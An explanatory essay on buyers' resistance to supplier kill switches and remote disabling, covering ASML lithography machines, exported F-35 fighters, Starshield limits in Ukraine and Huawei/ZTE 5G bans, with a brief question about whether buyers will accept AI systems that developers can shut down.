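# Buyer resistance to supplier kill switches and remote shutdown, and what it implies for AI

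## What a supplier's kill switch is and why buyers object

A kill switch is a function that lets someone stop a product from working. Farm machinery, chipmaking equipment, printers and office software can all have one, and the seller often controls it.

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. They took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million and moved some more than 700 miles to Chechnya. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, that the combine harvesters would not start there because someone had locked them remotely. Their account relies on a single unnamed contact in Melitopol. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine that drew on the CNN report, wrote that the dealer, Agrotek, had disabled the machines.

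Few people would object to that use, since thieves had taken the harvesters from the dealer's own yard. Objections begin when the function still works after the sale, so that somebody else can stop a machine the farmer has fully paid for. Below, "kill switch" means a switch the supplier controls, unless the text says otherwise. "Remote disabling" means stopping a product, or removing one of its functions, over a network after delivery. It is usually called a "lockout" when the supplier has disclosed the function, can reverse it and ties it to a stated event such as theft or a missed payment.

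### Four ways to stop a product

The quickest way to shut down a machine remotely is a direct command. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits on chips and cost more than €200 million each. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by the Bangkok Post, that ASML could remotely shut off the EUV machines at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, if China invaded Taiwan. The sources were anonymous and ASML declined to comment. A direct command gives the buyer no grace period, and the machine stops working until someone reverses the command or defeats the lock. The contact in Melitopol said the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to defeat the lock, and could otherwise sell the harvesters for parts. An owner who distrusts the supplier can disconnect a machine beforehand, but then loses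 any updates that come over the same connection.

An expiring licence or key stops the product, or drops it to a lesser mode, when a date passes or a payment lapses, without any command from the supplier. Disconnecting the product does not prevent this, because it stops unless the supplier renews the licence or key. But the buyer usually knows the date and has full use of the product until then, which leaves time to find a replacement. In the consumer column *You bought it. They can still switch it off*, Komando (2026) gives household examples. HP sells subscription ink that stops printing when the customer cancels, even if the cartridge is full. Mercedes charges a yearly fee to unlock horsepower that the car's engine already has, and a driver who does not pay keeps a working but slower car.

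Withdrawal of support works more slowly. The supplier refuses the updates, parts or data that a product needs, and the product degrades. (Refusing to renew a licence is strictly a case of this too, except that a licence ends on a fixed date.) How long the buyer has depends on the machine and on who else can repair it, and the evidence about ASML is mixed. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop without ASML's spare parts. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, was more doubtful about the effect of a possible American ban on servicing machines in China, as 王 (2026) reported in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* for the Chinese news site Guancha. Fouquet said that if ASML left its Chinese customers' factories, someone else would start servicing the machines at once under another brand. The machines would not necessarily stop, and ASML would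 lose its control over them. He said this had already happened to other equipment makers.

Both accounts may be right, because they concern different machines. ASML has not been allowed to sell EUV equipment to China, and Fouquet had older tools in mind, some built on technology that is ten or twelve years old. Fouquet also had a reason to play down what a servicing ban would achieve, since ASML opposes it. The remark about control is still useful, because a supplier that services a machine knows its condition and can threaten to leave, and it loses both advantages once it has left.

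The last way is to suspend a hosted service. Because the service runs on the supplier's own computers, the buyer has little or nothing to keep running. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. The company complained in a statement, carried in PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), that it had lost access to its own data despite "fully paid-up licences". Employees lost Outlook and Teams, and Nayara turned to an Indian provider for temporary communications, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

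Microsoft restored the services within days, while the lawsuit was before the court. The refinery had meanwhile cut its output, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, both effects of the sanctions. So the suspension immediately disrupted email and records but did not stop the pumps and furnaces. It would have done much more harm to a buyer whose production ran on the hosted service.

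Advance notice makes a suspension much easier on buyers. When Belkin closed the servers behind its Wemo smart-home devices in January 2026, it gave owners six months' warning, but it paid partial refunds only on devices still under warranty. Owners of older devices lost the app and remote access without a refund. Komando advises such buyers to choose products that run on the home network without an outside server, which means products without this kind of switch.

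### Who can pull the switch

Much of the disagreement over kill switches is about who controls them. A supplier may act in its own interest, as Belkin did when it decided that the Wemo servers were no longer worth running. Futurehome, a smart-home company, went further after a bankruptcy. It imposed a subscription of $117 a year on roughly 30,000 customers and used a software update to reduce the device to a manual switch for those who declined.

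A government may also force a supplier to act. State compulsion usually means the power of a supplier's home government to order it to cut off customers or spy on them, which worries buyers of exported weapons such as the American F-35 fighter. Pressure can also come from outside the supplier's home country. Microsoft, an American company, suspended services to Nayara, an Indian customer, after the EU imposed sanctions. Nayara called the cut-off unilateral and argued that neither Indian nor American law justified it, so it is disputable how much Microsoft was obeying the law and how much it was choosing to be cautious. ASML also faces foreign pressure. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would bar it from selling or servicing chip machines in China and would put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A supplier's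 good character doesn't protect buyers from compulsion, because even an honest company that wants to keep its customers may have to cut them off.

A lender that finances a car or a phone may also arrange to lock it when the borrower misses payments, and the borrower has normally agreed to this in the loan contract. An intruder who steals a supplier's access has no agreement with the buyer, but can shut down any machine the supplier could, which may include every connected machine of a given model. Even a buyer who trusts the supplier completely therefore has to consider how well it protects its passwords.

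A remote lock can also serve the machine's owner. The dealer in Melitopol had an interest in a lock that worked against looters, and TSMC seems to see its own position similarly. Mark Liu, then its chairman, told CNN that nobody could control the company by force, because an invasion would leave its factory "non-operable". Bloomberg reported that ASML had reassured the Dutch government on the same point. As long as the owner, the supplier and the friendly governments all fear the same invader, a remote shut-off is a shared defence. The same shut-off becomes a threat to the owner only if their interests diverge.

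### Hold-up

A supplier can profit from a kill switch without using it. Once a buyer has invested and cannot easily change suppliers, the supplier gains the power to demand new terms, which economists call hold-up.

A hypothetical manufacturer spends €1 billion on a factory designed around one machine that only one company can service. Over its life, the factory should bring in €1.1 billion after all running costs, including the agreed service charges, for a profit of €100 million. Closing it and selling everything would bring in €200 million. Before building, the manufacturer could refuse any price it disliked. Once the factory is built, the supplier can raise its charges by up to €900 million before the owner would do better to close. An increase that large would leave the owner with only €200 million of the €1 billion it spent. A manufacturer that expects to pay more than €100 million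 extra will not build the factory.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, used a printing press to illustrate the logic. A publisher leases the press for $5,500 a day, but the owner could get only $3,500 from the next-highest bidder, so the publisher can try to force the rent down by nearly $2,000. The owner can also put pressure on the publisher. A newspaper with no other press available cannot miss an edition, so the owner can allege breakdowns or high maintenance costs and ask for more. Even a threat to remove the press in breach of contract is credible, because the delay would hurt the publisher before a court could help.

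A remote switch makes that last threat easier to carry out, because nobody has to send a crew to dismantle the press. The gap between the supplier's terms and the buyer's next best option limits the supplier's power, which is why Fouquet's claim about rival service firms matters. If another company could look after the manufacturer's machine for €150 million more than the supplier charges, the supplier could extract at most €150 million.

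Klein and colleagues expected buyers to protect themselves by keeping standby facilities that would otherwise not be worth having, holding larger stocks, and investing less in equipment that ties them to one partner. These defenses cost money even if no supplier ever misbehaves. Some buyers purchase the asset outright. Newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally do not, and the economists suggest this may be because books can be delayed more easily. By that reasoning, the buyers whom an interruption would hurt most should resist kill switches most strongly.

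A cheaper protection is the supplier's fear of losing future business, which Klein and colleagues thought was a major reason contracts hold in practice. This fear discourages a company from raising its prices. It does much less when a government orders the company to cut off a customer, because the government does not bear the lost sales. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, but members of Congress still introduced the MATCH Act.

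### Spying and disabling

A backdoor is a hidden means of access that a product's owner does not know about or did not agree to. People often mention backdoors and kill switches together, but spying and disabling a product cause different harms. Spying takes information and is most useful to the spy when it goes unnoticed for years, whereas the owner of a disabled product finds out at once. The two also require different defences. Strong encryption protects a company's messages, but keeping its machines running takes other measures, such as a stock of spare parts.

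Buyers fear spying and shutdown together because anyone who can install new software on a machine can, in principle, make it copy data or stop working. With the stolen harvesters, people could track the machines to a particular Chechen village as well as lock them. TNW (2024) reported that ASML's machines could be shut down through the software updates they need during maintenance. It also speculated that a kill switch might already exist in ASML's millions of lines of code, though a supplier that can update the code can also add one later. ASML says that it cannot access its customers' proprietary data, which may well be true, but that addresses only the fear of spying. Inspecting a product before purchase does not settle the matter either, because the inspection covers only the software installed at the time and not later updates.

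### Weaponized interdependence

Governments noticed the value of such positions long ago, and the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named the practice of exploiting them "weaponized interdependence". Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that global networks of money, data and production distribute power unevenly. The networks grow around a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the condition as one in which an actor exploits its place in a network for bargaining advantage. A state also needs domestic institutions that let it use its position. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could spy through the internet's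 hubs but lacked the institutions to order internet companies to cut other countries off, whereas in financial messaging it and its allies could do both. The leverage is weak where a market has many sellers and no hub, as with oil.

Farrell and Newman expected the targets to insulate themselves from the networks, or to build others, once staying did them more harm than good. They gave the example of China, which began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers after the United States moved to exclude the Chinese firm ZTE from global supply chains. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made the same prediction about the MATCH Act in October 2026, saying that it would speed up China's development of competing technology, as Zhang (2026) reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* for the Global Times. Neither source is neutral, since Dassen has an interest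 in protecting ASML's sales and the newspaper is state-run. The theory also implies that buyers will put up with a dependence they dislike for as long as they benefit from it, and ASML's Chinese customers were still buying its machines.

Many AI models run on their developers' computers, where a developer can cut off a customer much as Microsoft cut off Nayara. Many safety researchers want people to keep the power to shut these systems down. An AI system's disposition to allow this is called corrigibility. If buyers avoid products that a supplier can switch off, will they also avoid AI that its developer can shut down?

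## The F-35 and other exported weapons

A country that buys a fighter aircraft may need it most in a war that the seller's government opposes. In March 2025 that worry focused on the F-35, an American stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds and 16 armed forces fly. The United States had just stopped giving Ukraine military aid and intelligence, and an old rumour resurfaced that the Pentagon could disable exported F-35s remotely. Within about a week, news outlets in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain had covered the rumour, according to TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. People online claimed that the aircraft's eight million lines of code contained a backdoor. The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025) noted that others urged Canada to cancel its order.

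Two customers answered first. Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, said on 5 March that he had no indication that a remote shut-off was possible. Two days later the Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the aircraft from outside, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. Lockheed Martin referred reporters to both statements. The F-35 Joint Program Office, the Pentagon body that manages the aircraft for all its operators, followed on 18 March. "There is no kill switch," it said, in a statement that appears in an article on Lockheed Martin's website. (Nvidia denied in similar terms, later that year, that its AI chips had one.)

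TWZ knew of no evidence against the denial, but the denial concerned only a direct command. The office also promised every operator "full functionality and support". That promise is weaker because a future president could break it by withdrawing support from an F-35 fleet, which would require no hidden code.

### What the aircraft needs from the United States

Before a sortie, the ground crew loads a mission data file, which describes the radars and missiles the pilot may meet. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman calls it the aircraft's electronic battle manual. The F-35's computers compare signals from the sensors with this file, so the aircraft can identify a target while transmitting very little. They also use the file to plot the route on which enemy radar is least likely to detect the aircraft. An F-35 with a poor file can still fly, but it loses much of the benefit of stealth.

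A US Air Force unit programs and tests these files for foreign customers at American facilities. The customers pay the full cost, yet US policy bars them from running independent tests outside the continental United States and reserves certain tasks for American citizens. Britain, Australia and Canada share a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, with a staff of about 90. Sweetman says that updates must be rapid and frequent during a conflict, which is when a quarrel with Washington would do the most harm.

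The file reaches the aircraft through a logistics network called ALIS, which the Pentagon is gradually replacing with a newer one, ODIN. Mechanics also use it to track each aircraft's condition, look up repairs and order parts. After a flight, the crew uses it to download sensor recordings, which analysts can use to improve the next file. Neither ALIS nor ODIN is connected to the flight controls, as The Aviationist points out, so cutting a country off from them would not stop an aircraft in the air or prevent the next take-off.

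Spare parts are harder to replace than data links. Operators draw parts from a worldwide pool, and Lockheed Martin and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, keep the technical data that another repairer would need. Many of the electronic boxes arrive sealed, and an air force has to send them back to an approved facility when they fail. The stealth coating also needs special equipment. Even the US military, with full access to the system, runs short of parts. A buyer shut out of the pool would be unlikely to get parts from smugglers, because manufacturers make even small components to very fine tolerances and the US government controls them closely.

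Losing software upgrades would affect an F-35 more slowly. The Aviationist compares an F-35 without them to an old smartphone, which still makes calls but gradually stops running new apps. The aircraft would keep its existing abilities but would not get the new radar, weapons and electronic warfare functions that other operators receive.

An F-35 also needs missiles and bombs, satellite links and targeting information, and many European countries get most of these from the United States. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, argued that for such a country, dependence on American mission data is not the main problem. His point applies most strongly to Germany, which chose the F-35 to carry American nuclear bombs. The United States keeps custody of those bombs until just before use, so Germany could not carry out the mission alone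 with any aircraft. Bronk's argument implies that a country seeking independence would have to replace much more than its fighters, not that the F-35 is safe to depend on.

### What would fail first

TWZ expects an isolated fleet to start becoming unusable quickly, while The Aviationist stresses that the aircraft would still fly. Both can be true, because an air force may have aircraft that can fly but that it would not risk against modern air defences. Neither publication estimates how many weeks or months the decline would take, but how each input works suggests a likely order of decline.

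If Washington also withheld satellite communications and shared intelligence, the buyer would lose those first, because they are continuing services and can end within hours. Mission data would go out of date more slowly. The last file would work just as well at first, and in peacetime it might serve for months, but it could be dangerously out of date within weeks against an enemy that was moving its missile batteries and altering its radars.

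American officers have said that a squadron can operate for about 30 days without connecting to ALIS, the central logistics system. That figure describes a temporary disconnection after which support resumes, so it is a poor guide to how long an isolated air force would last. Mechanics could keep paper records and work from memory, but repairs would be slower and less reliable.

After that, spare parts would be the limit, and how long they lasted would depend on stocks and on how much the aircraft flew. A country with 40 jets might strip 10 for parts to keep the other 30 flying, then strip 10 more. How quickly missiles ran out would depend on the fighting. The lack of upgrades would become serious only over years. A cut-off would therefore hurt a country at war far sooner than one at peace, which would have some time to negotiate.

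A cut-off would also harm the United States. TWZ notes that disabling a customer's aircraft through ALIS or ODIN, if that is even feasible, would breach the contract and could endanger the rest of the F-35 fleet. Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer, adds that the United States depends on its allies too, since British and other European companies are deeply involved in American weapons programmes. These risks may deter Washington from a cut-off over a minor dispute, but they are less reassuring to a country that fears a president who would accept the damage.

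### What the buyers did

The governments most willing to consider alternatives had no F-35s when the rumour spread. Several governments that already flew the jet, or would soon receive it, decided to buy more.

Portugal was the first to voice doubts. Its defence minister, Nuno Melo, said on 13 March 2025 that the United States might limit use, maintenance or components. He was describing the withdrawal of support, and Portugal had not yet ordered any of the aircraft. The government has still not ruled the F-35 out. In July 2026 the minister said that a technical evaluation and the geopolitical context would both count (ECO, *Ministro da Defesa promete substituição dos caças F-16 para “breve”*, 2026). In September João Gomes Cravinho, a former defence minister, said that buying the F-35 would be a serious mistake (Valduga, *Ex-ministro da Defesa de Portugal diz que comprar o F-35 seria um*,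 2026). The American bid was still competing with European ones in October (Newdick, *U.S. Makes F-35 Push As Portugal Weighs F-16 Replacement*, 2026).

Spain went further in August 2025, when its defence ministry said it would choose between the Eurofighter, which Spain helps to build, and a future European fighter. Fear of a cut-off may have played some part, but the government had also promised to spend most of its new defence money in Europe, and Spanish factories would gain from a Eurofighter order.

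Canada had more to lose by leaving the F-35 programme, because in 2023 it had signed a contract for 88 aircraft, worth about $14 billion to Lockheed Martin. In March 2025, while President Trump was threatening tariffs and suggesting that Canada become the 51st state, Defence Minister Bill Blair said that Ottawa was looking at alternatives. By October 2026 Canada had committed to only 16 aircraft, and its review of the purchase had no deadline (Buckby, 2026, *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets*). The first two jets arrived that month, but the review continued (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase*).

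Several motives overlap in the Canadian case. Buckby notes that the country's procurement chief, a former fighter pilot, had called the F-35 unaffordable. Saab, the Swedish maker of the rival Gripen, has offered to build its aircraft with Canadian companies (Pugliese, 2026, *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab*). Industry sources said Ottawa was considering a mixed fleet of more than 88 aircraft (Charron, 2026, *Ottawa eying larger fighter jet fleet of F-35s and Gripens*). A mixed fleet would leave Canada with aircraft to fly if American support stopped, but it would need two sets of parts and training. Canada would also still depend partly on the United States, because the Gripen E uses an American engine.

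Switzerland had planned to buy 36 F-35s for a price it believed was fixed, but Washington then asked for more money. In December 2025 the Swiss government decided to buy only as many as its budget of six billion francs would cover. Some politicians had called for cancellation that August, after Trump imposed a 39 percent tariff on Swiss goods. The government reduced the order because of cost, and its defence department had publicly rejected the kill-switch story. The department also admitted that Switzerland could be fully independent only if it developed its weapons entirely at home, which the department considered unrealistic.

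In Germany, the pressure to cancel an order for 35 F-35s came partly from people with an interest in a rival aircraft. A labour representative at Airbus, which helps build the Eurofighter, called for cancellation in March 2025. Wolfgang Ischinger, a former head of the Munich Security Conference, said cancellation might be worth considering if Washington restricted German F-35s as it had restricted Ukraine's F-16s, an older American fighter. The government did not cancel the order that year, and the nuclear mission gave it a strong reason to continue.

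Denmark had perhaps the best reason to worry, because Trump wanted to take control of Greenland, which belongs to the Danish kingdom. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said in March 2025 that he regretted his part in choosing the F-35. The government still decided in October to buy 16 more, which would raise the fleet from 27 to 43. Belgium, which had ordered 34, announced in July 2025 that it would add 11. Britain had announced in June that it would buy 12 more F-35s, in a version that can carry American nuclear bombs.

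These decisions suggest that fear of a cut-off has delayed orders and strengthened rivals but has seldom decided a purchase by itself. The article on Lockheed Martin's website attributes the unease mainly to political and economic uncertainty, and says the rumour gave allies cover to express it. That explanation suits the manufacturer, but the purchases are consistent with it. They are also consistent with hold-up, since Denmark and Belgium had already paid for pilots, hangars and training, and another F-35 therefore cost them less than the first aircraft of a different type. Bronk estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35. A government in that position may buy more from a supplier it distrusts because switching would leave it weaker for years.

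### The exceptions Britain and Israel sought

In March 2006, long before the rumour, Britain's minister for defence procurement, Lord Drayson, told American senators that Britain would not buy the F-35 without the technology to operate it independently. The dispute centred on the source code, the human-readable form of the aircraft's software, which lets programmers inspect and change the software without asking the manufacturer. Britain's threat to leave carried some weight because it was the largest foreign contributor to the aircraft's development and had not yet signed up for production.

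In May 2006 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the aircraft with "operational sovereignty". Britain signed the production agreement that December. But in 2009 American officials said no partner would receive the source code. By Sweetman's account, which TWZ quotes, Britain had also asked for its own reprogramming laboratory, asked again in 2006 and was finally refused in 2009. It ended up with a share of the laboratory in Florida. British staff can work on their country's mission data there, but on an American base and under American rules.

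Britain obtained a political promise while it could still walk away, but learned what the promise excluded after it had committed itself. Large buyers can have this worry too, as the Pentagon did in its 2026 dispute over the AI model Claude.

Israel is the only operator with an agreement to fly outside the ALIS network, install its own software and carry out the most thorough level of maintenance independently. Its version, the F-35I, therefore avoids several of the weaknesses that would first cripple another country's fleet. Israel still needs spare parts from abroad, although TWZ reports that it seems to have additional ways to get them. The agreement also shows that much of the other buyers' dependence is a matter of American policy, since engineers could give them more control over the aircraft if Washington allowed it.

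### Turkey and Ukraine

The United States has excluded a paying F-35 customer once. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the programme, with the support of other partners, mainly because Turkey had bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles. Washington refused to deliver aircraft and parts that Turkey had already paid for, and Lockheed Martin's supply chain dropped Turkish companies that had made components for years. Turkey kept developing its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, while negotiating to return. The case shows that an ally can lose access for buying from another supplier, but it offers little evidence of how a working fleet would decline, because the Turkish air force had not yet taken its aircraft home.

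Ukraine has experienced supplier control during a war. Its forces rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In September 2022 Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, saying that SpaceX would have become complicit in a major escalation. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive that autumn, which SpaceX disputed. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. SpaceX also used its control for Ukraine's benefit in early 2026, when it blocked unregistered terminals that Russian forces had been using.

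Starshield, the military version of Starlink, runs over the same satellites, and the Pentagon is its biggest customer. On the night before 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals on Ukrainian drones and vehicles began to lose their connections when they moved quickly. *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Ukraine's forces had received no warning. At first, terminals failed at speeds from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour. Within a day or so they were working at up to about 160. Terminals that Ukraine speed-tested elsewhere in Europe worked normally, which makes a general fault unlikely.

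A soldier in a trench keeps a good connection under a limit of 160 kilometres an hour, but the limit cripples a drone that has to catch a Russian jet-powered drone flying at about 400. One commander of a strike unit compared the effect to a nuclear attack and said all operations were on hold. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, thought the disruption to military operations had been brief and that civilians had suffered more. Units that depended on fast drones evidently lost much more than others, because the supplier, or whoever was instructing it, had removed one function and left the rest running.

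Who gave the order is still in dispute. Musk said the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decided any limits. Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). They said Defense Department leaders had received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed. A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request, and the White House did not answer when Reuters asked whether someone else there had. At the time, Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries because he blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the midterm elections.

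In November SpaceX gave Ukraine's defence ministry another explanation, saying that it was "not imposing any restrictions" and that the trouble was technical (Hourani, 2026, *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack*). President Volodymyr Zelensky did not believe this, because daily tests in different directions kept giving the same result. The uncertainty is itself a disadvantage for Ukraine. A government can decide whether to give way if it knows who has cut it off and why, but Ukraine has had to bargain with two parties that each deny responsibility.

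The limits also depend on location. According to military sources cited in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026), Ukraine already could not use Starshield against targets inside Russia, and by late November the speed limit applied only over Russian-occupied Ukrainian territory. The sources said that Ukraine had cancelled some missions and lost a great many drones on others. Ukrainian crews usually intercept Russian drones over the occupied territory, so the limit also weakens air defence. Zelensky also objected that treating the occupied areas differently partly recognised them as not Ukrainian.

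Ukraine has asked Washington and SpaceX to lift the limits, but it keeps using the service because it has no equivalent to switch to during a war. In early December, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Washington had not finished work on the contracts for Ukraine's Starshield service, according to *Владимир Зеленский заявил о слабости Украины без Starshield*, a report by the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва. Rubio added that Starlink was working normally in Ukraine as far as the United States knew.

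## Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese-made infrastructure

The governments that excluded Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment, from their 5G mobile networks did so because of what they believed China's government could make the companies do. None of them published proof that either company had built a kill switch, whereas Ukraine could measure the limits on its satellite terminals.

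In August 2018, Australia warned its mobile operators about vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government", meaning orders given outside the courts (Australian Government, 2018). The guidance named neither China nor any company. The government warned that operators using such vendors might fail to protect their networks as the law would require from that September. Huawei then announced that the government had banned it and ZTE from supplying 5G equipment.

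### Australia's argument

The reasoning needs five premises. The government stated most of them and left the one about updates implicit.

1. People will depend on 5G for services whose failure could endanger them.
2. A vendor can change its equipment after delivery, through updates.
3. The vendor's home government can order it to misuse that access.
4. An operator cannot confine the vendor to harmless parts of the network.
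5. Technical safeguards cannot reduce the remaining risk enough.

If all five hold, an operator cannot safely use the vendor, however honest the vendor has been so far.

The claim about dependence was a forecast. Ministers expected the threat to grow as 5G began to connect electricity and water systems, driverless vehicles and remote surgery.

Much of a 5G network is software, which the vendor keeps correcting and updating for years. Huawei funded and staffed a centre in Britain that examined its code under government supervision, but a clean inspection could not cover later updates. Without this continuing access to the software, a foreign government's power over a vendor would matter much less once operators had installed the equipment.

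Critics of Huawei cited China's 2017 National Intelligence Law as evidence of state compulsion. Article 7 obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. The text does not mention switching off foreign networks, and lawyers Huawei consulted argued that it gives no authority to demand backdoors. Australia's test does not depend on that dispute, because its term "extrajudicial" reflects a wider doubt about whether a Chinese company could refuse a Communist Party order and expect a court to support it.

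Operators had long limited how much they needed to trust a vendor by dividing the network into a core and an edge. The core checks who may connect, routes calls and data, and handles billing. The edge is the radios that link phones to the core. An operator could buy the two from different companies and guard the core closely. The Australian government argued that in 5G, sensitive functions gradually move towards the radios, so the division disappears over time. Others doubted that the change would go so far. In January 2020 Britain still thought it safe to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the edge, but excluded it from the core.

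Even where the division between the core and the radios holds, it protects better against spying than against a shutdown. Keeping a vendor out of the core shields subscriber records and call routing, but phones in a district still lose service if the vendor's radios there stop working.

The premise about safeguards had the least published evidence behind it. Ministers said they had found "no combination of technical security controls" that would be sufficient, but they published no tests. In 2020 Simeon Gilding, a former senior official at Australia's signals intelligence agency, gave some of the reasoning, writing that his colleagues had asked what they could do if they had a law like China's and a 5G vendor to direct. They concluded that they could do a great deal and plausibly deny it, and that the buyer would already have spent too many billions to turn back. This is a form of hold-up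 in which a government exploits the supplier's position.

### Huawei's replies and the charge of protectionism

Huawei answered that it had served Australia safely for nearly 15 years. It also said it would never hand Australian customers' data to Chinese spy agencies, according to AOL's *Australia bans Huawei from 5G network over security concerns* (2018). In 2019 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he would refuse any order to harm customers, and the company offered to sign "no-spy" agreements with governments.

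A company's good record is evidence about its intentions, but Australia was worried about pressure the company might be unable to resist. The promise about data also didn't cover the danger of a shutdown, though the government had listed the network's integrity and availability as concerns, along with the confidentiality of its traffic.

Huawei still had a fair complaint, because it could do nothing to pass Australia's test. Improving its code or opening it to inspectors would not change the legal system of its home country. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, argued in *5G and National Security* that this kind of screening assesses a foreign government's control over its vendors rather than the vendors themselves. It compared the distrust to that faced by American online services after the 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. A Chinese buyer could apply Australia's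 test to an American supplier and reach the same conclusion.

China's government urged Australia to abandon "political biases" and accused it of inventing excuses to discriminate, according to TechCentral, a South African technology site. As a charge of protectionism, this is weak against Australia, which had no large maker of mobile network equipment to protect and whose operators lost a supplier that some of them already used. The charge is stronger against Europe, where Ericsson and Nokia would probably win most of the replacement orders. That gives some governments a second reason to accept the security argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

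### The American order against ZTE

In April 2018, four months before Australia's decision, China faced the same danger as a buyer when the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE had admitted to illegally sending American equipment to Iran and North Korea, and the department found that the company had then lied about disciplining the staff involved.

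The order worked only by withdrawing support, without any command being sent to ZTE's factories. ZTE needed American chips for its products and Google's licensed software for its phones, and within about four weeks it announced that its main operations had ceased. President Trump intervened in May, saying that too many Chinese jobs were being lost because of the ban. The ban ended in July, after ZTE had paid a $1 billion fine, placed another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the Americans.

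The case showed Chinese leaders how quickly the United States could stop one of their largest technology companies, and it strengthened the argument for making chips at home. Chinese officials later came to suspect that American chips might themselves contain kill switches. Foreign operators that used ZTE's equipment could also see that a decision in Washington had endangered their supply of parts from China. But ZTE's own conduct gave Washington legal grounds to cut it off, so the case does not show that the United States would do the same to a blameless customer.

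### What removal costs, and who pays

Britain changed its policy because of that kind of indirect dependence. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and they were no longer confident that they could manage the risk. In July the government replaced its 35 percent limit with a ban on buying new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020, and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected these measures and the earlier limits together to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

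British operators therefore have about a year left. The long deadline kept costs down because operators replace network equipment periodically anyway. If a radio has one year of useful life left when the deadline arrives, the operator loses only that year of use. A shorter deadline would have forced operators to scrap equipment with several good years left and to compete with each other for engineers.

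In the United States, the largest carriers used little Chinese equipment, but many small rural ones had bought it because it was cheap. Congress set up a programme in 2020 to help them replace it and provided $1.9 billion. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved $4.98 billion in costs, so it could at first promise only about 40 percent of each claim. Some carriers said they could not finish the work, and others warned that they might have to close parts of their networks. Congress supplied the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024.

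Germany chose a narrower remedy. In July 2024, its interior ministry agreed with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica that the operators would remove Huawei and ZTE components from the 5G core by the end of 2026. They have until the end of 2029 to replace critical functions in the systems that manage the rest of the network. The agreement largely left out the antennas, which make up by far the biggest part of a mobile network.

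That exemption may not last. Germany's network regulator plans to classify every function of a 5G base station as critical, according to dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026), which relays reports by Handelsblatt and Golem. The interior ministry could then ban particular manufacturers. The regulator says that base stations perform central security and control functions and that a fault could spread beyond one region, which resembles Australia's reasoning in 2018. All the operators call the classification disproportionate, and Deutsche Telekom says it would put coverage quality at risk. As of early November 2026, the regulator had not adopted the plan, and there was no official cost estimate.

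The European Union is trying to turn such national choices into a common rule. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months from the publication of the EU's list of high-risk suppliers to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine parmi les pays à* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G* reports that national governments have since suggested a more flexible deadline that would take account of the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives.

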